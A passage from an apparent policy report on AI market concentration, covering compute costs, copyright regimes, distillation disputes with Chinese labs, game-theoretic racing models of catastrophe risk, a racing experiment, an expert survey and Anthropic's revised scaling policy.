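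Computing power is also not enough by itself. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3 and DeepSeek used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ to train R1. At the chip prices used earlier for the American threshold, that computing would cost roughly $490 million for Grok 3 and $5 million for R1. The two models scored almost the same, at 139.1 and 139.7. DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason before answering, which raised its score cheaply. A skilled research team can evidently make up for having much less computing power, at least at a company following others.

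Companies have withheld products from the EU without giving up frontier AI development. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he took this back within days. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next image-capable models in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. Its complaint was mainly about using Europeans' data under privacy law, not about copyright or the AI Act. Meta lost European customers for those models but kept building them for other markets.

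### Comparing countries

If free access to training data were the main thing a developer needed, Japan and Singapore should have done well.

| Place | Main rules on copying for training | Closest to the record in Jan–Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Courts decide what counts as fair use | OpenAI and Anthropic (record) |
| China | No explicit exception for AI training | Moonshot (5.2 points behind) |
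| EU | Copying allowed unless the owner opts out | Mistral (19.2 points behind) |
| Japan | Broad exception for data analysis since 2019 | No developer in Epoch AI's data |
| Singapore | Broad exception for data analysis since 2021 | No developer in Epoch AI's data |

The ranking is almost the reverse of what the argument about data costs predicts. Epoch AI found that every model to set a record from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Four of the ten developers in the table above are Chinese, even though China makes companies pass a government security assessment, mainly to control political content, before they offer a chatbot to the public.

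This shows that a generous copyright exception is not enough to produce a frontier developer, but not that copyright rules are harmless. The United States has far more venture capital and computing power than Japan or Singapore, and it has many of the most experienced researchers. China has a huge home market and many engineers, but American export controls limit its access to the best chips. There are only five places to compare and at least as many differences between them, so nobody can isolate the effect of one law.

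The five places also differed less in practice than in law. American developers scraped most of the web without paying while courts considered whether this was legal. None of the five has required any developer to license all its training data, so the comparison includes no example of the rule critics fear most.

The EU's weak record is easier to misread, because the AI Act applies to Mistral but also to any foreign company that offers a model in the EU. The Act's compute threshold may still affect these companies differently. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest 2024 model, about twice the threshold, while DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro in 2026, just below it. Mistral would have the heavier duties for a new model trained with the same compute as its 2024 model, while DeepSeek would not have them for V4-Pro, even though V4-Pro is the better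 model.

### Ways around the rules

Downloading a model lets a newcomer skip most of the cost of training. DeepSeek did this in January 2025, when it further trained a Llama model from Meta on answers from its own R1 model. A company that starts this way never copies the original training data, so a duty to pay for copying may not apply to it.

European courts have disagreed about whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. If the Munich view prevails, companies that download a model could also face copyright claims.

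Developers can avoid a country's rules on copying by training abroad if those rules apply only to copying within the country. In the London case, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that any of the training took place in Britain. The EU has tried to close this gap with the AI Act, which requires every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to adopt a policy to comply with EU copyright law. The Act's preamble states that this applies wherever the developer trained the model, but courts have not settled how far the requirement reaches. A country that wants copyright payments from foreign developers will probably have to make them a condition of selling a model there, as the EU has begun to do, and not only of training it.

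**Distillation** replaces some training data with another model's output. The newcomer sends many questions to a stronger model, stores the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If a million answers average 5,000 tokens (word fragments) each, and the stronger model costs $15 per million tokens, the answers cost $75,000. The newcomer still needs a model to start from, so distillation alone reduces the need for books and web pages but doesn't remove it, whereas distillation into a downloaded model can.

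Distillation is common and often uncontroversial, since many developers use their largest model to train their smaller ones. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, but breaking those terms is not necessarily illegal.

### Did distillation close the gap with China?

In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

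Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). In the same article, an unnamed US official said Washington regarded distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

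The dates weaken the specific claim about Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot released K3 only 37 days later, on 16 July. Artificial Analysis (2026) also described Fable 5 as unavailable in a note published on 16 June. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, which can take weeks, but it must have built most of K3 before Fable 5 came out. It could also have distilled earlier Claude models.

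Test results don't settle the question either. A model that only imitates another should do worse on unfamiliar problems, and the gap between the best American model and Moonshot's widened when Artificial Analysis moved to harder private tests in October. But in July, Moonshot's K3 came second on Artificial Analysis's private test of long office tasks, ahead of OpenAI's best model. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that Alibaba's small Qwen 3.8 27B, released in August, matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Alibaba could have done that by distilling its own much larger Qwen model, so a small model's strong performance is not evidence that it was copied from an American one.

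Distillation was more plausibly "one factor among several." DeepSeek's published methods for saving computation also explain part of its progress, and distillation doesn't explain why Chinese companies came closer to the frontier than European ones, even though both could send questions to the same American models. The official may, however, be relying on intelligence that the agencies have not published, such as records of accounts and traffic.

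The answer matters for concentration because distillation depends on the leaders' models. It can increase the number of companies a few months behind the frontier, but a company that only distils has no stronger model to distil from once it catches up. If American developers blocked distillation, some followers would fall further behind without any change in copyright or safety law.

### What the number of developers can prove

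Computing costs have risen throughout this period, so a fall in the number of frontier developers is not evidence against any particular rule. In the earlier free-entry example, the market supported five firms when the fixed cost F was 4. If more expensive computing raises F to 9, the market supports three firms. If a new law then adds 1 to F, it supports two. Someone who saw the number fall from five to two might blame the law for all three exits, though it caused only one.

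A stable number of firms can be just as misleading. Suppose computing raises the fixed cost F to 9 while the number of buyers quadruples. Without a new law, the market would grow from five firms to seven. A law that added 7 to each firm's fixed cost would keep out two firms and leave the number at five.

California's law and the EU's rules did not close the market, since Meta returned and Thinking Machines released its first models after both had taken effect. But both sets of rules exempt some developers from the heavier duties, so this is weak evidence about laws without such exemptions.

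The record cannot show how compulsory copyright payments would affect entry, because the licences that developers bought were optional. If a court or legislature makes payment compulsory, researchers could compare entry before and after the change among companies that train from scratch and companies that start from downloaded models. Both groups would face the same chip prices, but the comparison would have to allow for the far larger number of chips that companies buy to train from scratch.

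## Models of racing: does the number of labs change the risk?

Researchers use mathematical models of racing to study whether fewer developers would be safer, because nobody can run the same race once with three labs and once with six. Racing means developing faster, or with less care, than a company would choose if its rivals held back too. In most of the models, adding labs raises the risk of catastrophe. In one, adding labs beyond two lowers it, mainly because that model rests on a different assumption about whose recklessness causes the catastrophe.

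### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because their AI never gets built.

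How fiercely the teams compete depends on μ and on their enmity, e. When μ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Enmity measures how bad a team thinks a rival's success would be, from e = 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to e = 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety). Cutting precautions improves a team's odds of winning but adds to the danger only if that team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so a team with more rivals has less reason to be careful. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

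Risk is higher still when teams can see each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader has safety s and is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its expected gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The second team does better by overtaking if s is above Δ/e, so the leader cuts its own safety to Δ/e and wins. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90%. Extra teams tend to narrow the gap between the top two, which averages μ/(n + 1) with n teams. If μ and e are both 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

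More teams can lower the risk if each knows only its own capability. Strong teams then take full precautions and only weak ones take risks, and when there are many teams, the winner is unlikely to be a weak one. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

Changing the reward for winning can reduce the risk without reducing the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every team to donate part of the prize. The pledge makes winning less valuable and losing less bad, so teams have less reason to cut corners. For two teams that can see each other's capabilities, with μ and e at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 49% if both pledge half the prize to causes that they value 60% as much as keeping the money.

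### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. The fixed pool is relevant to lab closures because a closed lab's chips and engineers stay in the industry.

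In the model, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to make them worse off. Dziuda explained in an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

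Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose AGI gives the winner a payoff of 10 if it is safe and gives everyone a payoff of −100 if it is not, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. The winner then expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. If a rival is going to build AGI anyway, a firm that stays out expects −20, while a firm that joins the race with an even chance of winning expects −16, the average of −12 and −20. Joining is therefore better than staying out, even though both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would give each of them 0.

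Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, each can put the extra resources into safety as well as speed, and the risk can fall. Above the critical size, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Cheaper computing could therefore reduce the risk in a market with few firms and increase it in a crowded one.

Adding a cautious competitor can also help. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues found that a public project that put safety before speed could lead private firms to be more careful. They also found that firms can benefit from industry-wide rules, because these relieve the pressure to keep up. So a company that asks for regulation may not be trying to shut out newcomers.

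The assumption of a fixed pool of resources fits better when labs exit than when they enter. Key staff from Inflection went to Microsoft, and key staff from Adept went to Amazon. But xAI brought in billions of dollars of new investment, so its entry probably enlarged the pool as well as dividing it among more labs.

### How much delay will a lab accept?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) keeps each lab's computing power the same however many labs there are. The model covers a "takeoff" period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between research into stronger models and serving customers. Slower development gives safety research more time to catch up before each advance. A catastrophe at any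 lab wipes out the value of every lab.

Gan measures the pressure to rush by asking how much safer a month's delay must make the industry before a lab will accept it. This minimum is the lab's hurdle:

Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which makes later profits worth less.
- κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning commercial leadership. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lab that is a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds.
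- Π is the prize for the lab that wins.
- B is what every lab keeps if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins. Gan sets Π at three times B.

The hurdle rises with N partly because each lab accounts for only 1/N of the industry's danger. A lab that waits a month bears the whole burden of waiting but provides only 1/N of the safety that an industry-wide delay would bring. The rest of the hurdle comes from the greater chance that a slower lab will lose the prize to one of its N − 1 rivals.

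With two labs, the hurdle is 2 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 1 × 3/5 = 5.0% a month. The 3/5 becomes 3/6 with three labs and 3/7 with four.

| | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

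Adding a fifth lab changes nothing in this scenario, because four labs already spend everything but the 5% for safety on research. The common rule is the single research share that would maximise the labs' combined value. It has the lowest hurdle because it includes all of the danger and gives no lab a head start.

None of these probabilities is a forecast. The 75% chance that three labs cause a catastrophe is an assumption, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model calculates how the probability changes with the number of labs, but that result also depends on κ, which nobody has measured.

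Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe for three racing labs. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, so the gap between racing and restraint shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the assumed chance for racing labs is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs stop at half their computing power, because impatience alone pushes them past that point. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%. These estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed, so they may understate the risk in Gan's scenario, but they are low enough to make the scenario's usefulness doubtful.

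The model's largest omission is customers. Four labs that use 95% of their computing power for research and 5% for safety have none left to serve customers, but the model includes no penalty for this. A real lab would hesitate to give up its revenue, so the model probably overstates how much competition increases the computing power that labs devote to research.

In Gan's scenario, the reward for being first affects the risk more than the number of labs does. Removing one of three labs lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. Keeping all three but halving κ, which measures how much speed affects the prize, lowers it to 49%, and setting κ to zero lowers it to 12%. Profits that a lab keeps whoever wins also make it more careful, much as charter value restrains a bank's owners. If the prize made up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the chance of catastrophe would be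 49%.

### When each lab brings its own danger

The main version of Gan's model assumes that an industry moving at a given pace is equally dangerous however many labs it has, so each lab is less dangerous in an industry of four than in an industry of two. This isolates how competition affects each lab's choices, but in reality a new lab doesn't make the existing labs' AI models safer.

Gan also tried a version in which each lab brings a fixed amount of danger, equal to a third of the total in the three-lab case. A lab then counts the same share of the danger however many rivals it has, and the hurdle becomes

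3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB)

This gives 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Adding labs beyond three doesn't make them race harder, because each extra rival lowers every lab's chance of winning.

The total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five. If three labs race at a pace that gives a 75% chance of catastrophe, the chance at the same pace would be 60% with two labs and 84% with four. A fourth lab gives the others a reason to slow down a little, but not enough to offset the risk it adds.

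### The White House Accord and shared findings

Gan applied the model to the White House Accord, under which six companies agreed to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so each lab gains as much as before from going faster, and in the model the race continues at the same pace.

Audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety work. If all three labs spent 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further, but the labs would respond to the lower risk by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety spending and a common limit on research, the chance would be 4%.

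If only one of the three labs promised to slow down by adopting the common rule's very low research share, its rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

The race disappears if every lab immediately publishes its discoveries about building stronger models. The labs then advance together, so none can gain a lead, and any lab's research raises the danger of the technology they all use. Each lab then has the same reason to slow down as the whole industry, and the hurdle falls to r, or 0.25% a month.

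This result describes an ideal case. If labs publish six months late, they can still compete for a six-month lead, and if they keep their best work private, they can still pull ahead. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read whatever the labs published. Sharing only safety findings would not have the same effect, since a lab could still get ahead by hiding its other research.

### When two firms can slow down together

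In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and keep to it. Real companies watch each other and respond, which might let them slow down without a law. In September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slower development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported the idea.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examined when two firms would do this out of self-interest. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β.

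Suppose the danger is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge. If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, because the extra profit from faster progress outweighs the risk. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is not stable, since a leader would do better to slow down for a while even against a rival that never does. Between those thresholds, the firms may race or keep pace with safety knowledge, depending on what each expects of the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

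Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, as do faster progress in safety research and more patient investors. This is only partly comforting, because firms respond to the danger they perceive, and a lab that wrongly thinks its models are safe will race.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder. Labs often have stronger models in private than they have released, so a firm could break an agreement and build a lead before its rival noticed. With the same danger of 0.9 and discount rate of 3, keeping pace with safety is worth 0.400 to each firm, relative to its current rate of profit. Cheating is worth 0.377 if the rival finds out after a quarter of a unit of time, but 0.410 if the rival takes a whole unit, so the firms can trust each other only in the first case.

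Armstrong and his co-authors seem to reach the opposite conclusion about information, since their teams take more risks when they can see each other. Those teams act only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can only respond by cutting safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a cheat later by racing, but only if they see the cheating. Their version is closer to an industry where a few companies release new models every few months.

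It also suggests a use for the accord that Gan's model rules out. If the companies showed each other what their unreleased models can do, they might trust each other enough to slow down together without a penalty clause. The accord doesn't require them to publish audit results, so it currently does little to build that trust.

Fudenberg and Koh don't vary the number of firms, so their paper doesn't prove that fewer labs would be safer. One reason to expect it is that an agreement among six labs would probably be harder to keep than one between two, because any of the six could break it in secret and each would have five others to watch.

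### Models in which competition makes firms more careful

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that the risk is highest with two rivals and falls as more are added. A year later, Polborn co-wrote the paper on AGI that found the opposite.

In the earlier model, each of N players decides how many restrictions to put on its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player's restrictions fall below an unknown threshold, a catastrophe destroys everyone. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize, and those with stronger technology are more likely to win.

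Let π be the value of the prize compared with the harm of a catastrophe, and α the advantage that greater strength gives in the contest (unrelated to Fudenberg and Koh's α). When risk rises in proportion to looseness, the chance of catastrophe is

απ(N − 1) / [απ(N − 1) + N(N + π)]

| Number of players | Strength matters moderately (α = 3) | Strength matters a great deal (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
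| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

The table uses π = 0.1, so a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. A single developer has nobody to beat and takes no risk. With two developers, each can gain a lot by taking slightly more risk than the other. With ten, a slightly stronger product rarely decides who wins, but a catastrophe still harms the firm that causes it as much as it would with two.

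Polborn's formula describes the safest stable outcome, but it is also stable for everyone to drop all restrictions, because one cautious player among reckless ones would fall behind without making anybody safer. If α is high enough, dropping all restrictions is the only stable outcome. The fall in risk also depends on winning being worth no more than avoiding a catastrophe. A founder who would accept an even gamble between winning the race and destroying the world could break that condition, and the most reckless player determines how much risk the others take.

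Competition can make firms more cautious than is in their own interest. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or test it privately and decide later. If being first brings a large market share, both may release too early. But if private tests reveal little and the firms' technologies are similar, each may wait to see whether the other's product proves safe after release.

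As the chance of an unsafe product rises, competing firms shift from releasing too early to waiting too long, compared with the timing that would maximize their joint profit. When that chance is very high, they wait whether they compete or cooperate. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and stop the harm, so it suits a faulty chatbot better than a system that has escaped control.

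Everyday failures give customers a more direct reason to demand safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* covers companies that build products on one supplier's model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. An agency with fewer such accidents has lower costs and can take business from its competitors. Competing companies therefore spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise the industry's profit.

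That doesn't mean each company spends more as competitors arrive. With moderately similar products and typical returns on safety training, each of five companies that do the training themselves would do about 17% less of it than each of two would, because each has fewer sales to protect. The supplier has more reason to invest as its customers multiply, but it doesn't capture all the benefit and may spend too little. The model excludes catastrophes by design, so it doesn't contradict Gan. It covers failures that customers can respond to by switching suppliers, such as bad advice from a travel agency, and they couldn't do that after an extinction.

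### Why the models disagree

In all the models of catastrophe, a lab gains from winning the race and gives something up to be safer. Much of the disagreement is about whose conduct causes the catastrophe and how much of that danger a lab takes into account.

| Model | Whose conduct causes the catastrophe | Effect of adding labs beyond two |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's | Usually more risk |
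| Gan, main version | Every lab's, with the total danger at a given pace fixed | More risk, because labs race harder |
| Gan, fixed danger per lab | Every lab's, with more danger from each new one | More risk, even where labs slow down |
| Polborn | The most reckless lab's | Less risk |

In Armstrong's model, a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins, and in the main version of Gan's model, each of N labs produces only 1/N of the danger. In both models, each lab therefore gives less weight to its own contribution to the risk as the number of labs grows. Players in Polborn's model can't discount their contribution this way, because whoever loosens restrictions furthest raises the risk for everyone, including itself, by the full amount.

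Polborn and Gan otherwise treat competition alike. In both models, a small extra effort raises a lab's chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of labs. This is 0.25 for two labs, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five, so extra rivals make that effort less worthwhile. Gan's main version reverses the effect only because each lab also counts a smaller share of the danger as the number of labs grows.

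Whether accidents at different labs are independent matters as much. Polborn assumes the technology becomes dangerous at the same point for every lab, so if one lab can safely reach a given level, all the others can too. In Gan's version with fixed danger per lab, each lab has its own chance of an accident, so every extra lab adds to the total risk. Frontier labs use similar methods, which supports Polborn's assumption, but their security, staff and testing differ, which supports Gan's. The number of labs matters more if the main worry is a stolen model or a careless release than if it is a hidden flaw shared by every advanced model.

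The models also differ on what happens to a departing lab's resources. In the paper on AGI, the remaining labs share the whole pool and spend more of it on safety. In Gan's model, the departing lab's chips leave the race. In a real exit, rivals would probably take over only some of the resources, since they can hire the engineers and rent the data centres but may not need all of them.

More frontier labs probably mean more risk, but the evidence is weak. Most of the models give this result, and risk can rise even if no lab behaves worse, because more labs can mean more chances of an accident. But nobody has estimated the models from data on AI companies, and small changes in their assumptions can reverse the effect of extra labs on each lab's behaviour. The next section describes experiments with human players that test some of those assumptions.

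The models' results are more similar when there is only one developer. That developer takes no risk in Polborn's model, and in Gan's it has the same hurdle as an industry under a common rule. Going from two labs to one should therefore improve safety much more than going from five to four. Still, the chance of catastrophe under the common rule is 6% in Gan's model, and neither model covers what a company might do with sole control of such a technology.

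### Losing a follower is different from losing a frontier rival

Most of these models give every lab the same chance of winning, so it makes no difference which lab exits. In Armstrong's version with public information, it does matter. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, with e = 1. The leader's safety equals its 0.1 lead, so the chance of disaster is 90%. That chance stays the same if the third team closes, but falls to 40% if the second team closes, because the lead grows to 0.6.

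Fudenberg and Koh similarly tie the danger to the most advanced firm alone. A follower matters in their model because it may catch up. If it is so far behind that the leader never expects it to catch up, its exit should make little difference to the leader's pace.

Finishing late reduces a lab's chances less in Gan's contest than in Armstrong's model. By Gan's formula, a lab that finishes four months after two evenly matched rivals still has a 27% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three finish together. The best open-weight models lag by about four months, so if Gan's value for κ is right, their developers are nearly full competitors, and losing one would slow the leaders. If the first lab to finish takes almost everything, as in Armstrong's model, losing one of these developers would hardly matter.

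Losing followers could even speed up the leaders. Followers that sell a similar model at a low price a few months later reduce what the leader can earn from its lead, so losing them would raise the prize for winning. In Gan's scenario, raising the prize from half of the industry's value to three-quarters raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. No model here includes low-priced imitators directly, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it is a reason to doubt the usual assumption that any exit slows the race.

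Followers also create dangers unrelated to racing. For example, if an open-weight developer left the market, misuse could fall without any change to the race at the frontier.

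## Experiments, expert surveys and lab conduct under competition

Researchers can check some of the racing models' assumptions by watching how people and companies compete. The evidence so far includes a simulated AI race, a large survey of experts and several well-documented decisions by leading labs. None of it compares a race between a few developers with a race between many. The best evidence on how the number of competitors matters comes from outside AI, from garages that test car exhausts.

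### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people online to play rival companies racing to develop a technology. Their main analysis covers 172 pairs. They had preregistered predictions that players would be more careful when carelessness was more dangerous, and that players' general taste for risk would affect their choices. Both predictions failed. Players took the unsafe option as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced.

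In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move at the same time. A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half steps. The unsafe move also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

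Only the winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of the player's moves that were unsafe. With a 60% maximum, a winner who made unsafe moves half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The formulas in the paper give the average earnings, in points, of players who never change their approach:

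| Maximum risk | Each of two players who are always safe | Each of two players who are always unsafe | An always unsafe player against an always safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

At the two higher risks, a careful pair would score far more than a reckless one. But a single unsafe move could raise a player's expected score even at the 90% risk level. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, one unsafe move wins the prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59. The rival can then draw level with an unsafe move of their own. This may be why players still chose the unsafe move 56% of the time at both risk levels.

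In a third group, with a maximum risk of 10%, they chose it 64% of the time. (One caption in the paper reverses this result, but the summary statistics do not.) Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing how the first two behaved. The groups also differed in nationality, which makes them harder to compare. South Africans made up 69% of the 10%-risk group, compared with 23% of the 60%-risk group and 43% of the 90%-risk group.

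After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied each other. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. For example, a player who made the unsafe move 50% of the time after a rival's safe move would make it about 70% of the time after an unsafe one. The effect was weaker in a second statistical model, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that model, for players who had just played safe, the odds were about a third higher after a rival's unsafe move, and the true effect could be zero.

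Fernández Domingos and Han also found more unsafe play among players who were behind, but the evidence for this is thinner than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this estimate was statistically clear in only one of the two full models. After making an unsafe move, players who were further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to make another. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, so the effect of position is hard to separate from a player's habits.

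The copying supports models in which developers watch and respond to each other, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, over models in which they choose a pace once. The experiment doesn't show how many developers there should be, because every race had exactly two players and the researchers changed only the risk. The setback also hit only the winner, so the game doesn't model a catastrophe that harms everyone.

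In earlier contest experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often took bigger risks when they had little chance of winning. Extra rivals reduce everyone's chances, so they may also increase risk-taking. Running the same race with two, three and six players for the same prize would be a much better test of this.

### Garages with more competitors

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, a study of vehicle emissions tests in New York State, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) measured competition and safety directly. Private garages run the tests, and state rules limit what they can charge, so they compete for customers in other ways. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say.

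The study used 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages and compared pass rates with the number of competitors nearby. Garages with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New garages used lenient testing to enter the market.

An invented example shows how more competitors can make cheating profitable. Suppose a regular customer is worth $200 to a garage in future repairs, and illegally passing the customer's car costs the garage $50 in expected fines. If failing the car has a 10% chance of driving the customer away, an honest test costs the garage $20 on average, which is less than the expected fines. If several other garages on the street raise that chance to 40%, an honest test costs $80 on average, so the garage loses less by cheating.

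The garage study is better evidence than the laboratory race about the effect of the number of rivals, because that number varied and the businesses were real. It is still a correlation, since areas with many garages may have different cars, which could affect how many pass. But cleaner cars would not explain why customers left more readily after a failed test, so competition probably did make garages more lenient.

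The evidence from emissions testing is harder to apply to AI developers. A driver with a polluting car wants the garage to cheat, whereas most of OpenAI's customers don't want a dangerous model, even if some want fewer refusals. A developer would also suffer from a catastrophe its model caused, while a garage loses almost nothing from dirty air. Garages are more like the companies that audit AI developers. If developers choose and pay their auditors, a larger supply of auditors could make audits both cheaper and more lenient.

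### What experts think

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

The experts gave competition between AI developers or states an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tying it for first place with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competition by 2030 at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so this is not an estimate of extinction risk.

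If companies and governments took "pragmatic" measures, the experts thought the chance would drop to 7%, one of the largest falls for any risk. But the survey didn't define those measures, so the experts may have had different ones in mind, such as safety standards or a treaty with China.

The experts were just as worried about power becoming concentrated among those who control AI. They gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe, and still 11% with pragmatic measures. Anyone who cites the survey to argue for fewer developers should also cite this result. The experts seem to have thought racing would be easier to fix than concentrated power, though the differences are small and the uncertainty is wide.

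The percentages deserve less weight than the experts' reasons. Specialists in a danger tend to give it higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do, and some members of this panel nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues report that experts named race pressure and the advantage of being first as causes of the most severe risks. In other words, competition causes harm indirectly, for example by leading a lab to release a model that can write cyberweapons. This supports the mechanism in the racing models. But the experts rated competition as a whole, so we can't use their answers to estimate what would change if six developers became three.

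### Anthropic loosens its commitments

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026 it dropped that commitment. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from stronger measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to take alone.

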